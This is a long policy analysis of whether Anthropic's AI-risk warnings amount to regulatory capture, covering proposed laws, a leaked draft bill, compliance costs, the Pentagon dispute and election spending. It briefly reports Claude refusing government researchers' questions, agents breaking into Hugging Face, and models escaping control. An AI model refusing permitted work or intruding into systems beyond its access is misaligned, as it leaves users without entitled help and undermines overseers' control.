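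Amodei says tests should settle whether open models are riskier. He also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, and this may make open weights safer. If a developer could leave a model's most dangerous knowledge out of the weights it publishes, an open model might pass the same test as a closed one. Anthropic's support for this research is modest evidence that it does not simply want open models to fail.

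### From disclosure to a power to block

Until 2026 Anthropic had mostly supported laws that made labs disclose more. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so strict rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Amodei argues that Mythos Preview has since shown that the dangers are real, and that frontier models now need something like the rules for aircraft.

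Under his June proposal, a qualified outsider would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and there would be protection against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for government-authorised private organisations.

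Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for AI progress to slow down. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed that every frontier lab embed outside evaluators with access similar to its employees'. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. In 2026 he believed that even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

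On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these ideas into five principles for a law and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the law would apply only to frontier companies and that Amodei gave no figures for the thresholds in his fifth principle.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic had done |
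|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Labs assess the risks of training and using a model internally, as well as selling it | Begun such assessments |
| Testing | Agencies or licensed testers examine models, and regulators can block their release, training or internal use | Let outsiders test some models before launch |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier lab admits them | Begun working with them |
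| Waiting period | A much more capable model cannot help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work | Adopted a trial wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | An agency can stop models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.) Amodei said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he insisted that no security incident had caused the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models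 until it could better detect misuse.

### Slowing down alone and together

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier, replied to the September essay that the leading labs can slow down without anyone's permission. No law forces Anthropic to train a new model. If its leaders think the pace is reckless, they could slow their own company and leave their competitors alone. The six-week delay in November shows that Sacks was right that a single lab can slow down on its own.

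A lab that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. For a lab three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) also reports Amodei's argument that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. A delay by the most careful lab therefore does little to protect the public unless the least careful lab delays too.

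The effect of the proposed waiting period depends on whether every lab has to follow it. Suppose one lab finishes a model in January and its nearest competitor finishes an equally good one in April. If only the first lab waits 90 days before using its model for research, both labs start using theirs in April and the lead disappears. If both have to wait, the first lab starts in April and the second in July, so the first keeps its three-month lead. A lab would therefore ask for a common rule whether it sincerely wanted to slow down or merely wanted to stay ahead.

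How much the law favoured the leader would depend on its wording. The wait would apply to a much more capable model, so lawmakers would have to define what the model is compared with. If it were compared with other companies' models, the April model in the example would be exempt and the second lab would catch up. If it were compared with the same company's previous model, every company that made a big advance would have to wait, and the ranking would tend to stay the same. This would be particularly frustrating for a company trying to close a large gap.

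Agreements between competitors to slow down also resemble a cartel, a group of companies that agree to compete less. Suppose two labs each spend $5 billion on a new model every six months, mostly to avoid losing customers to the other. If they agree to train one model a year, each saves $5 billion a year and their customers wait longer for better products. The labs could describe the agreement as a safety measure and still keep the savings. Amodei wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant that no lab would have to fall behind, but customers might object because they benefit when labs try to get ahead of each other.

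American antitrust law restricts such agreements, so Amodei wants the government involved. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that he suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Chinese critics also raised the monopoly objection. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of using "regulatory monopolies" to keep China down.

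An exemption would look less like cover for a cartel if a public agency set the pace, the labs kept competing on price, and outsiders could check that the labs spent the extra time on safety. Amodei's November proposal meets the first condition, since an agency would set the thresholds. His embedded evaluators could help with the third. They could also examine Anthropic's schedules to see whether it chose to delay its next model or had fallen behind, which outsiders cannot now tell.

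Other critics worry more about the agency. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that Amodei discussed aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also predicted that incumbents would write rules that only companies with large legal teams could follow. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 gave Anthropic first-hand reason to take the worry about officials seriously.

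### Can METR be independent?

Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside the labs. METR grew out of the research centre of Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy and one of Anthropic's first trustees. Another lab could reasonably hesitate to let an organisation with this history read its internal messages.

METR's main answer is that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It relies on donations, though it has accepted free use of the companies' models and computing credits. This rule removes the most obvious temptation, which is to please a client who might otherwise hire another evaluator. METR still has a weaker incentive to please the labs because it needs their cooperation to do its work, and the rule cannot remove the influence of old friendships or shared beliefs.

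These ties could lead METR to go easy on Anthropic out of loyalty, or to exaggerate the dangers of every model because its staff share the movement's fears. METR's finding that Anthropic's model remained well below human engineers at AI research does not fit a pattern of exaggeration, but it would not reassure someone who suspects favoritism. To check for both biases, governments could have evaluators without ties to EA or Anthropic repeat some of METR's work at several labs and compare the results.

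Evaluators' limited access may be a bigger problem than their loyalties. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting evaluators but says that neither has given them the full access of an employee, because the labs have trade secrets to protect. Even an independent evaluator can verify much less than the September essay promised if she sees only selected documents.

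### The leaked bill

In October, between Amodei's two essays, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The bill was considerably weaker than the essays. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only when the danger was both imminent and foreseeable, and great enough to kill or severely injure over 50 people or do damage worth over $1 billion. The danger would have to come from hacking, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

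Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to suspend the model. Registered evaluators would assess the labs and would have 72 hours to report any imminent danger. The labs could pay these evaluators directly as long as their pay did not depend on the results, a looser rule than METR sets for itself.

The most disputed clause would have overridden state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, the same subjects covered by the state laws Anthropic had helped to pass. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* treats the clause as contradicting the company's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The two are consistent if the draft counts as a strong law, but many safety advocates thought it did not.

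Commentators compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker and might even have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. To Hashim, it looked like a victory for the company's business interests. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, took a milder view and called the draft "pretty reasonable". He thought it gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did, but was weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write further rules. He added that someone who cared about safety might want to limit those powers if they didn't trust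 the president to use them fairly.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded within days. According to Mowshowitz, Cimino said that any override of state law should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that Anthropic would revise the clause to leave states a larger role. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation elsewhere. He said that the damage threshold came from California's law, and that a court should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model could be abused. He also noted that the draft would let a court stop a lab from using a model internally, and would require labs to report a model that escaped and got into outside systems.

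Mowshowitz was not satisfied, because he thinks a government facing a possibly irreversible disaster must be able to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards. He notes that the Hugging Face break-in would have fallen far short of the threshold for blocking.

The draft is strong evidence that Anthropic protects its own interests in Washington, but it does little to show that the company uses fear against competitors. The high threshold and the need for a judge would protect every frontier lab. They would have especially helped Anthropic, because the narrow jailbreak that led to 18 days of lost sales in June would probably not have met the standard. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 feared that industry influence would produce weak rules, and the draft fits that concern much better than it fits Andreessen's story about bootleggers.

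Anthropic's public position then changed. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Eleven days later Amodei wrote that a federal law should be primarily a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. The October draft was perhaps a misjudgement if Anthropic's lobbyists now ask for the same things in private, but if they keep circulating something weaker, the essays don't reliably show what the company wants.

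Many people who worry about AI think even the November principles are too weak. Mowshowitz doubts that lawmakers can require risk reports in a way that prevents a careless lab from filing empty ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that safety experts said the proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Such a ban would hurt Anthropic far more than the rules Amodei proposed. Amodei opposes stopping development because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and believes it can be built safely.

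### What compliance would cost

A safety law written in good faith could still help the largest companies. Suppose that writing safety plans, hiring auditors and reporting incidents costs every developer $10 million a year, an invented figure. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but about 0.015 percent for one that brings in $65 billion. Relative to revenue, the smaller company's burden is 130 times as heavy. Lawfare has published the general argument that new rules may entrench the companies best able to comply with them and delay newcomers or keep them out.

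The laws that Anthropic backed reduce this effect by exempting small developers. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and keeps its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A bill in Utah, which failed in 2026 after the White House opposed it, drew the line at the same two figures, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. If the whole $10 million fell only on companies above the revenue line, the burden would look like this:

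| Annual revenue | Share of revenue without an exemption | Share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | None |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $2 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $65 billion | About 0.015% | About 0.015% |

The exemption most helps companies that the cost would have ruined. The computing threshold also excludes nearly everyone. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second at 40 percent of its top speed. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips can do the same work for less money, but a company that can afford a training run on this scale is not a tiny startup. For such a company, $10 million adds about 7 percent to the cost of the run.

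The $500 million threshold does not help mid-sized challengers. A company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million would take on the full $10 million compliance cost. With a 5 percent profit margin, it would lose about 40 percent of its profit. It might put off growing, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department. Lawmakers could avoid the sudden jump by phasing in the duties as revenue rises from, say, $500 million to $5 billion. Even without a phase-in, the company could recover the cost by raising its prices about 2 percent, which is a nuisance but would rarely decide who wins the market.

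Differences between state laws add to the cost. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued in December that inconsistent requirements are especially expensive for smaller businesses. If he is right, overriding state law would help challengers as well as large companies, and Amodei's November proposal to let states go further would be harder on the challengers. That complicates the charge, since safety advocates attacked Anthropic in October for wanting a single national standard.

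The power to block or delay a model could matter more than paperwork. Suppose a challenger expects its first successful model to bring in $40 million a month, and a regulator takes three months to approve it. The delay costs the challenger $120 million, twelve times the hypothetical compliance bill. An established lab may lose more in total, but it can keep selling its previous model while it waits, whereas the challenger may have nothing else to sell. Amodei's proposals would create this kind of delay, unlike the disclosure laws Anthropic supported in 2025. He could reduce the problem by asking for deadlines, after which a model could go on sale unless the regulator had found a specific danger.

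Revenue exemptions also protect open-weight developers less than they seem to. A start-up that gives its model away and earns little would escape the heaviest duties in California, but Meta and Nvidia would not. The June proposal for mandatory testing used a threshold of computing power, so it could apply to a start-up with almost no revenue. If passing the test required safeguards that work only on a company's own servers, an exemption from fees would not help the start-up publish its model.

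The laws Anthropic has backed so far therefore pose little threat to its rivals. The ones it now proposes pose more of a threat, though they have few details yet. The standard it supports for open models will be the test of its intentions. It could accept that a developer may publish weights that add little to what people can already download. If it instead insists on controls that only a closed service can provide, even for abilities that are already free to download, the rule would protect Anthropic's sales and do almost nothing for safety.

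## How the charge became a political campaign against Anthropic

Anthropic had to make its case for new laws to an administration that distrusted it. In May 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Donald Trump's AI adviser, counted the company among the "AI doomers" who wanted too much regulation. He also objected that Anthropic had hired several officials from the Biden administration and had links to Open Philanthropy, and that Amodei had gone to the World Economic Forum instead of Trump's inauguration. Before the 2024 election, Amodei had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris and called Trump a "feudal warlord". By September 2026, Trump was attacking Amodei by name, and officials were using "effective altruism" as a term of abuse.

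### Sacks and Clark

In October 2025 Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media quotes him describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He wrote that people would have to acknowledge the creature as real before they could tame it. His mild advice to AI companies was to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

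Sacks answered on X on 14 October. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he thought was hurting start-ups.

Clark's essay is thin evidence of regulatory capture. He did tell readers to be afraid, but capture also requires a rule that favours the company. Anthropic had backed California's SB 53, the obvious candidate, but that law mostly spared start-ups. Sacks had a stronger case that Anthropic encouraged states to regulate, since it had lobbied that spring against a proposal in Congress to stop them. But calling the company "principally responsible" overstates its role. State legislators such as Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado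 led the work on these laws, and some of Anthropic's EA critics accuse it of lobbying to weaken bills in California and New York.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a longer answer a week later. Crypto News Navigator quotes him as writing that Anthropic, the administration and leaders of both parties "want the same thing", for AI to benefit Americans and for the country to keep its lead. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. Agreement about goals doesn't answer Sacks, though, because a company could share every aim of the government and still prefer rules that burden its competitors.

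### Two uses Anthropic refused

The administration next quarreled with Anthropic over a $200 million contract the company had signed in July 2025 with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for two exceptions: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

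Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives a different reason for each, neither of which concerns human extinction. It argues that current models are too unreliable to run such weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The first objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

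Negotiations broke down on 27 February 2026. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Anthropic said the government had never publicly applied the label to an American company. Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that he also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Taken literally, that order could have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, two large shareholders that were also military contractors. Anthropic replied that the law covered only work done for Hegseth's department.

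Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| Law | Court | Result | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title 10, section 3252 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Unlawful (August 2026) | The law requires a bad motive, which Anthropic did not have, and the government was punishing it for speaking publicly |
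| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upheld, 2 to 1 (25 September 2026) | The department could reasonably fear that Claude would be unreliable, whatever Anthropic intended |

The appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusals to answer questions from researchers at a government agency and on Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would breach its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the department feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, but the judges thought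 it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Neither court ruled on whether Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI. But the department's argument closely resembled arguments that officials dismiss when AI companies make them. The department wanted to exclude a model because of what the model might do in a crisis, without showing that it had caused any harm.

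Seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that the reasons came after the decision, which Hegseth had announced four days before the formal finding. They also pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Mythos. That interest is hard to reconcile with a real fear of the supplier, though a buyer can distrust a company and still want its best product. The best-known signatories, including Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, served Democratic presidents, so the filing won't persuade anyone who already thinks Anthropic is partisan.

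Anthropic had filed its own request for a rehearing by mid-October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance. The Pentagon says it has already stopped using Anthropic's products. Unless the courts reverse the September ruling, its contractors can't use Claude on Pentagon work either.

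### Effective altruism becomes a slogan

Hegseth blamed the contract dispute on effective altruism. In his announcement, which the EA Forum post *Department of War* copies in full, he described Anthropic as "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism". He also accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

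The worry about a veto is serious, because voters can remove a government that fights a war badly but can't remove Amodei. But the department could buy elsewhere, and OpenAI soon agreed to supply it without the limits Anthropic had wanted. The reference to effective altruism adds nothing to the complaint. A civil liberties lawyer could object to mass surveillance, and an engineer to unreliable weapons, without having heard of the movement. Hegseth also didn't name any donor or trustee who had asked Anthropic to refuse.

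Officials returned to the theme in September, after Amodei called for AI development to slow down. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the department's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", from a post on X by the account of the department's chief technology officer. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, described groups linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that would handicap the United States against its competitors.

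Trump dismissed the warnings on 14 September, telling Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, "The whole thing is a hoax." Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* reproduces posts in which he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared the fear of AI with global warming, which he also considers a hoax. He predicted that people would soon learn that the doomsayers were working for others who did not have America's interests in mind. The published posts contain no evidence for this.

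Trump described the hoax as the idea that AI would take over the world and robots would march into cities. Amodei's warnings also cover hacking and biological weapons, and in June Trump's own government had taken hacking seriously enough to order limits on Fable 5. Trump was also unwilling to call Anthropic harmless. Babel's *Трамп назвав обманом побоювання щодо розвитку ШІ*, a Ukrainian report, says he claimed to have stopped Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things and thought Amodei was now posing as a perfect little angel. Someone can distrust a company and also find its favourite fear absurd, but they still have to say which of its other warnings are true.

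A week later, a memo about effective altruism was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and, in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, identify its writer as a political adviser to Trump who does not work in the White House. He wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network, and called their ties "The Anthropic knot". He accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living.

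Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy opponent because of his politics and his focus on safety. One senior official recalled that White House staff had advised against a meeting because Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump. These remarks suggest that effective altruism was a convenient label for a man the administration already disliked. But some people outside Trump's camp also dislike the movement. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous, and that its claims about AI safety were false.

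### The midterm elections

Both sides also spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
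|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($50 million), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million, not for elections), Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

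NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published just after the election, reports the spending and results. The side that wanted regulation apparently spent more, so neither side can claim it was heavily outspent. Both spent far less than Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million.

Anthropic gave Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network, two instalments of $20 million each. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the first as help for candidates. When Anthropic (2026) announced the second in July, it said that neither gift could be used to influence an election. The restriction matters less than it seems, because money that pays for a group's educational work frees other donors' money for its campaigns. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)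 gives the total as of the end of June, when Anthropic had given $20 million. The July gift brought the total to at least $100 million and Anthropic's share to at most about 40 percent.

Amodei's personal gift had no such restriction. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that Public First could spend it for or against candidates.

The July announcement is the clearest documented connection between one of Anthropic's warnings and its politics. Anthropic described the thousands of flaws Mythos Preview had found, argued that governments should be able to slow or block dangerous models, and said it was donating partly to draw attention to the policy debate. Critics are right that Anthropic used a model it had withheld to argue for new laws. But it did so openly, and the argument would be good if the danger was real.

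The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, who lost a June Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses election filings and gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million.

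The victory cost Leading the Future a large donation. After OpenAI employees protested, Greg Brockman, the company's president, abandoned a plan to give the network another $25 million. Both networks then largely avoided contested seats. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races by late October. The 41 victories are therefore weak evidence of the network's influence, since a donor who backs candidates in safe seats will nearly always pick winners. Some of the candidates it supported may not even side with it on policy. It spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state regulation of AI.

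In NBC's election-day exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Many were thinking about jobs, electricity and data centres, and probably few had read an essay by an effective altruist.

People connected with Leading the Future have also spread fear. In June the Midas Project, a watchdog group, traced a set of fake social media accounts to Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm. One of them, "JonathanDoomer", pretended to oppose AI and posted memes that promoted violence, which could mislead people about what AI's critics think. Build American AI replied that such accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

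### What the critics stand to gain

If Anthropic's interest in the outcome makes its warnings suspect, the people who tell the public to ignore them deserve the same suspicion. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) identifies Sacks as a venture capitalist as well as an official, and venture capitalists invest in the kind of start-ups he said he was defending. His concern for them is unsurprising, though this doesn't show that any particular investment influenced him. Andreessen and Horowitz have spent far more on politics than their $50 million for Leading the Future. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) puts their total for the election at $116 million, most of it for Republicans.

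Huang's company, Nvidia, would probably sell fewer chips if training slowed, and Amodei's proposal to keep advanced chips from China would also hurt it. Microsoft rents out computers for AI work, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has joined Huang in promoting a more hopeful view of AI. Meta and Nvidia also publish open-weight models, which mandatory safety tests might prevent them from releasing.

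OpenAI gained most directly from the Pentagon dispute, because it took over work that a competitor had lost. Its position on regulation is less clear, because its president, Brockman, spent $25 million on a campaign against strict rules while Altman publicly agreed with Amodei that the pace should slow. Brockman's spending is hard to reconcile with the claim that labs invent dangers to obtain regulation.

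Officials also have interests. The Pentagon wants to use what it buys without asking permission, and Trump has promised that AI will bring more growth than oil or the internet. He made that promise weeks before an election in which data centres were unpopular.

A chip seller would call AI safe whether or not it was, so the reassurance is very weak evidence. The people worth hearing are those who stand to lose from their opinion or have nothing to gain by it. The OpenAI employees who objected to Brockman's donations were arguing against lighter rules for their own employer. On the other side, Luccioni and LaCroix, who have no model to sell, think the talk of catastrophe is overblown, though they want more regulation than Sacks does.

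### Ties and guilt by association

The White House memo mixes facts about Anthropic with facts about people who share a label with its founders. Amodei's early pledge, his sister's marriage to the former head of Open Philanthropy and the company's first investors are on record. The claim that he helped build the movement is an exaggeration, since he joined early but others founded it. The memo also brings up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but Curi and Caputo note that its writer does not directly tie these topics to Amodei.

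A tie matters to the charge if it gave somebody money, votes or access that could have changed what Anthropic did. Karnofsky's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic and the $40 million for Public First Action both meet that test. Bankman-Fried, whom the memo also mentions, invested in Anthropic but had no say over the company. His fraud is therefore not evidence of how Anthropic judges a model, and effective altruists' views on shrimp are even less relevant.

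Anthropic's critics have a better argument than insults, which is that the company is asking for public authority for its views. It wants Congress to give the government power to block models, it wants outside evaluators in every lab, and it pays a group that campaigns for such rules. A senator who hears the same view from a lab, an evaluator, a research institute and a campaign group needs to know whether they reached it independently.

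Suppose she starts out thinking a danger has a 50 percent chance of being real, and each of the four advisers would judge correctly 80 percent of the time. If all four independently conclude that the danger is real, her estimate should rise to 99.6 percent. If three of them copied the fourth, it should rise only to 80 percent. Advisers who share friends and funders fall somewhere in between, and she can't tell where without knowing how they are connected.

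A company that seeks this kind of authority therefore owes the public an account of its network. It could list the advocacy groups and researchers it funds, the charities its founders and employees plan to support with their shares, and the people who have moved between Anthropic, the evaluators and the government. Anthropic has already published some of this, including its two gifts to Public First Action, but Daniela Amodei's remark that effective altruism is an outdated term is no substitute for the rest.

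Leading the Future's backers are also asking Congress to adopt their views, and they should give the same account. US law doesn't generally require nonprofits such as Build American AI and Public First Action to name their donors, so voters who see either group's ads may be unable to find out who paid for them.

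## The case that the warnings are sincere

When Trump called the fear of AI a hoax and Sacks called it a strategy, both implied that Anthropic's leaders don't believe what they tell the public. Four kinds of evidence suggest that the leaders do believe it: the founders' early writings, the business the company has given up, the outsiders who share some of its fears, and the statements of its own researchers. Each has weaknesses, and some of Anthropic's actions don't fit well with its warnings.

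### Fears older than the product

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark can't have invented their concerns about AI to sell Claude. Amodei was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, more than six years before Anthropic had a model to sell. In February 2018 he and Clark contributed to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which warned that AI would make hacking and online fraud cheaper. A year later both helped to announce GPT-2.

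The early writers could still have gained from their warnings. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 because it hoped to reduce the risks of AI, so a reputation for worrying about those risks was already worth money to a lab. The early writings also support some of today's warnings better than others. The 2018 report raised the fear of AI hacking eight years before Mythos Preview, but the 2016 paper mostly discussed accidents like the broken vase, which are very different from a swarm of agents taking over the internet.

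The founders also left a famous lab for a company that had no product. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026) reports that Benjamin Mann, one of the founders, later explained that safety had not been OpenAI's priority when it mattered. Ambition could also explain the move, which eventually made them billionaires, but they could not have counted on that in 2021.

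Amodei has at least been consistent about the dangers. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Amodei's long January 2026 essay on them fitted everything Amodei had said before. Mowshowitz often criticises Anthropic and would probably have pointed out a convenient change of mind.

### How much a costly act can show

A company can easily claim a belief it does not hold, so people who doubt its sincerity look for costly signals. A costly signal is an act that shows a belief because someone who did not hold that belief would lose too much by doing it.

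Suppose an observer thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or strategic, where a strategic firm issues warnings because they are useful and doesn't believe them. The company then gives up a profitable line of business for the sake of safety. A sincere firm would do this with probability 0.6 and a strategic one with probability 0.3. The observer's belief that the company is sincere should rise to:

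(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 2/3

Suppose the same act also wins the company good publicity and friends in government, so that a strategic firm would do it with probability 0.55. The observer's belief should then rise only to 0.30 / 0.575, or about 52 percent. The amount of money lost matters only if it makes a strategic firm less likely to act. Even spending a billion dollars is weak evidence of sincerity if a strategic firm would have spent it too.

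Several sacrifices are stronger evidence of sincerity than one if they are independent. Two like the first would raise the observer's belief to 80 percent, and nine would raise it above 99 percent. But a wish to be known as the careful lab might explain all nine. A strategic firm that had chosen this reputation would make most of the sacrifices that maintain it, so nine would be only slightly better evidence than one.

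### Amodei's nine choices

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 Amodei listed nine decisions from the past year that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. He was answering Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Two days earlier, Calvin had complained that Anthropic was not engaging with the main criticism of its leaked draft bill, and had listed nine things the company had done that he thought contradicted its concern for safety.

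| Choice | What it cost | Why a purely commercial firm might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting California's SB 53 and other state laws | Hostility in Washington | Disclosure is cheap for a company that already publishes safety reports |
| Strict biology safeguards | Scientific customers, whom rivals court with looser limits | Fear of lawsuits and scandal after an attack |
| Delaying Mythos-class models from February to June | Much of a lead of several months | Publicity and goodwill from large partners |
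| Asking for government power to block models | Intense political attacks | The power would also bind rivals |
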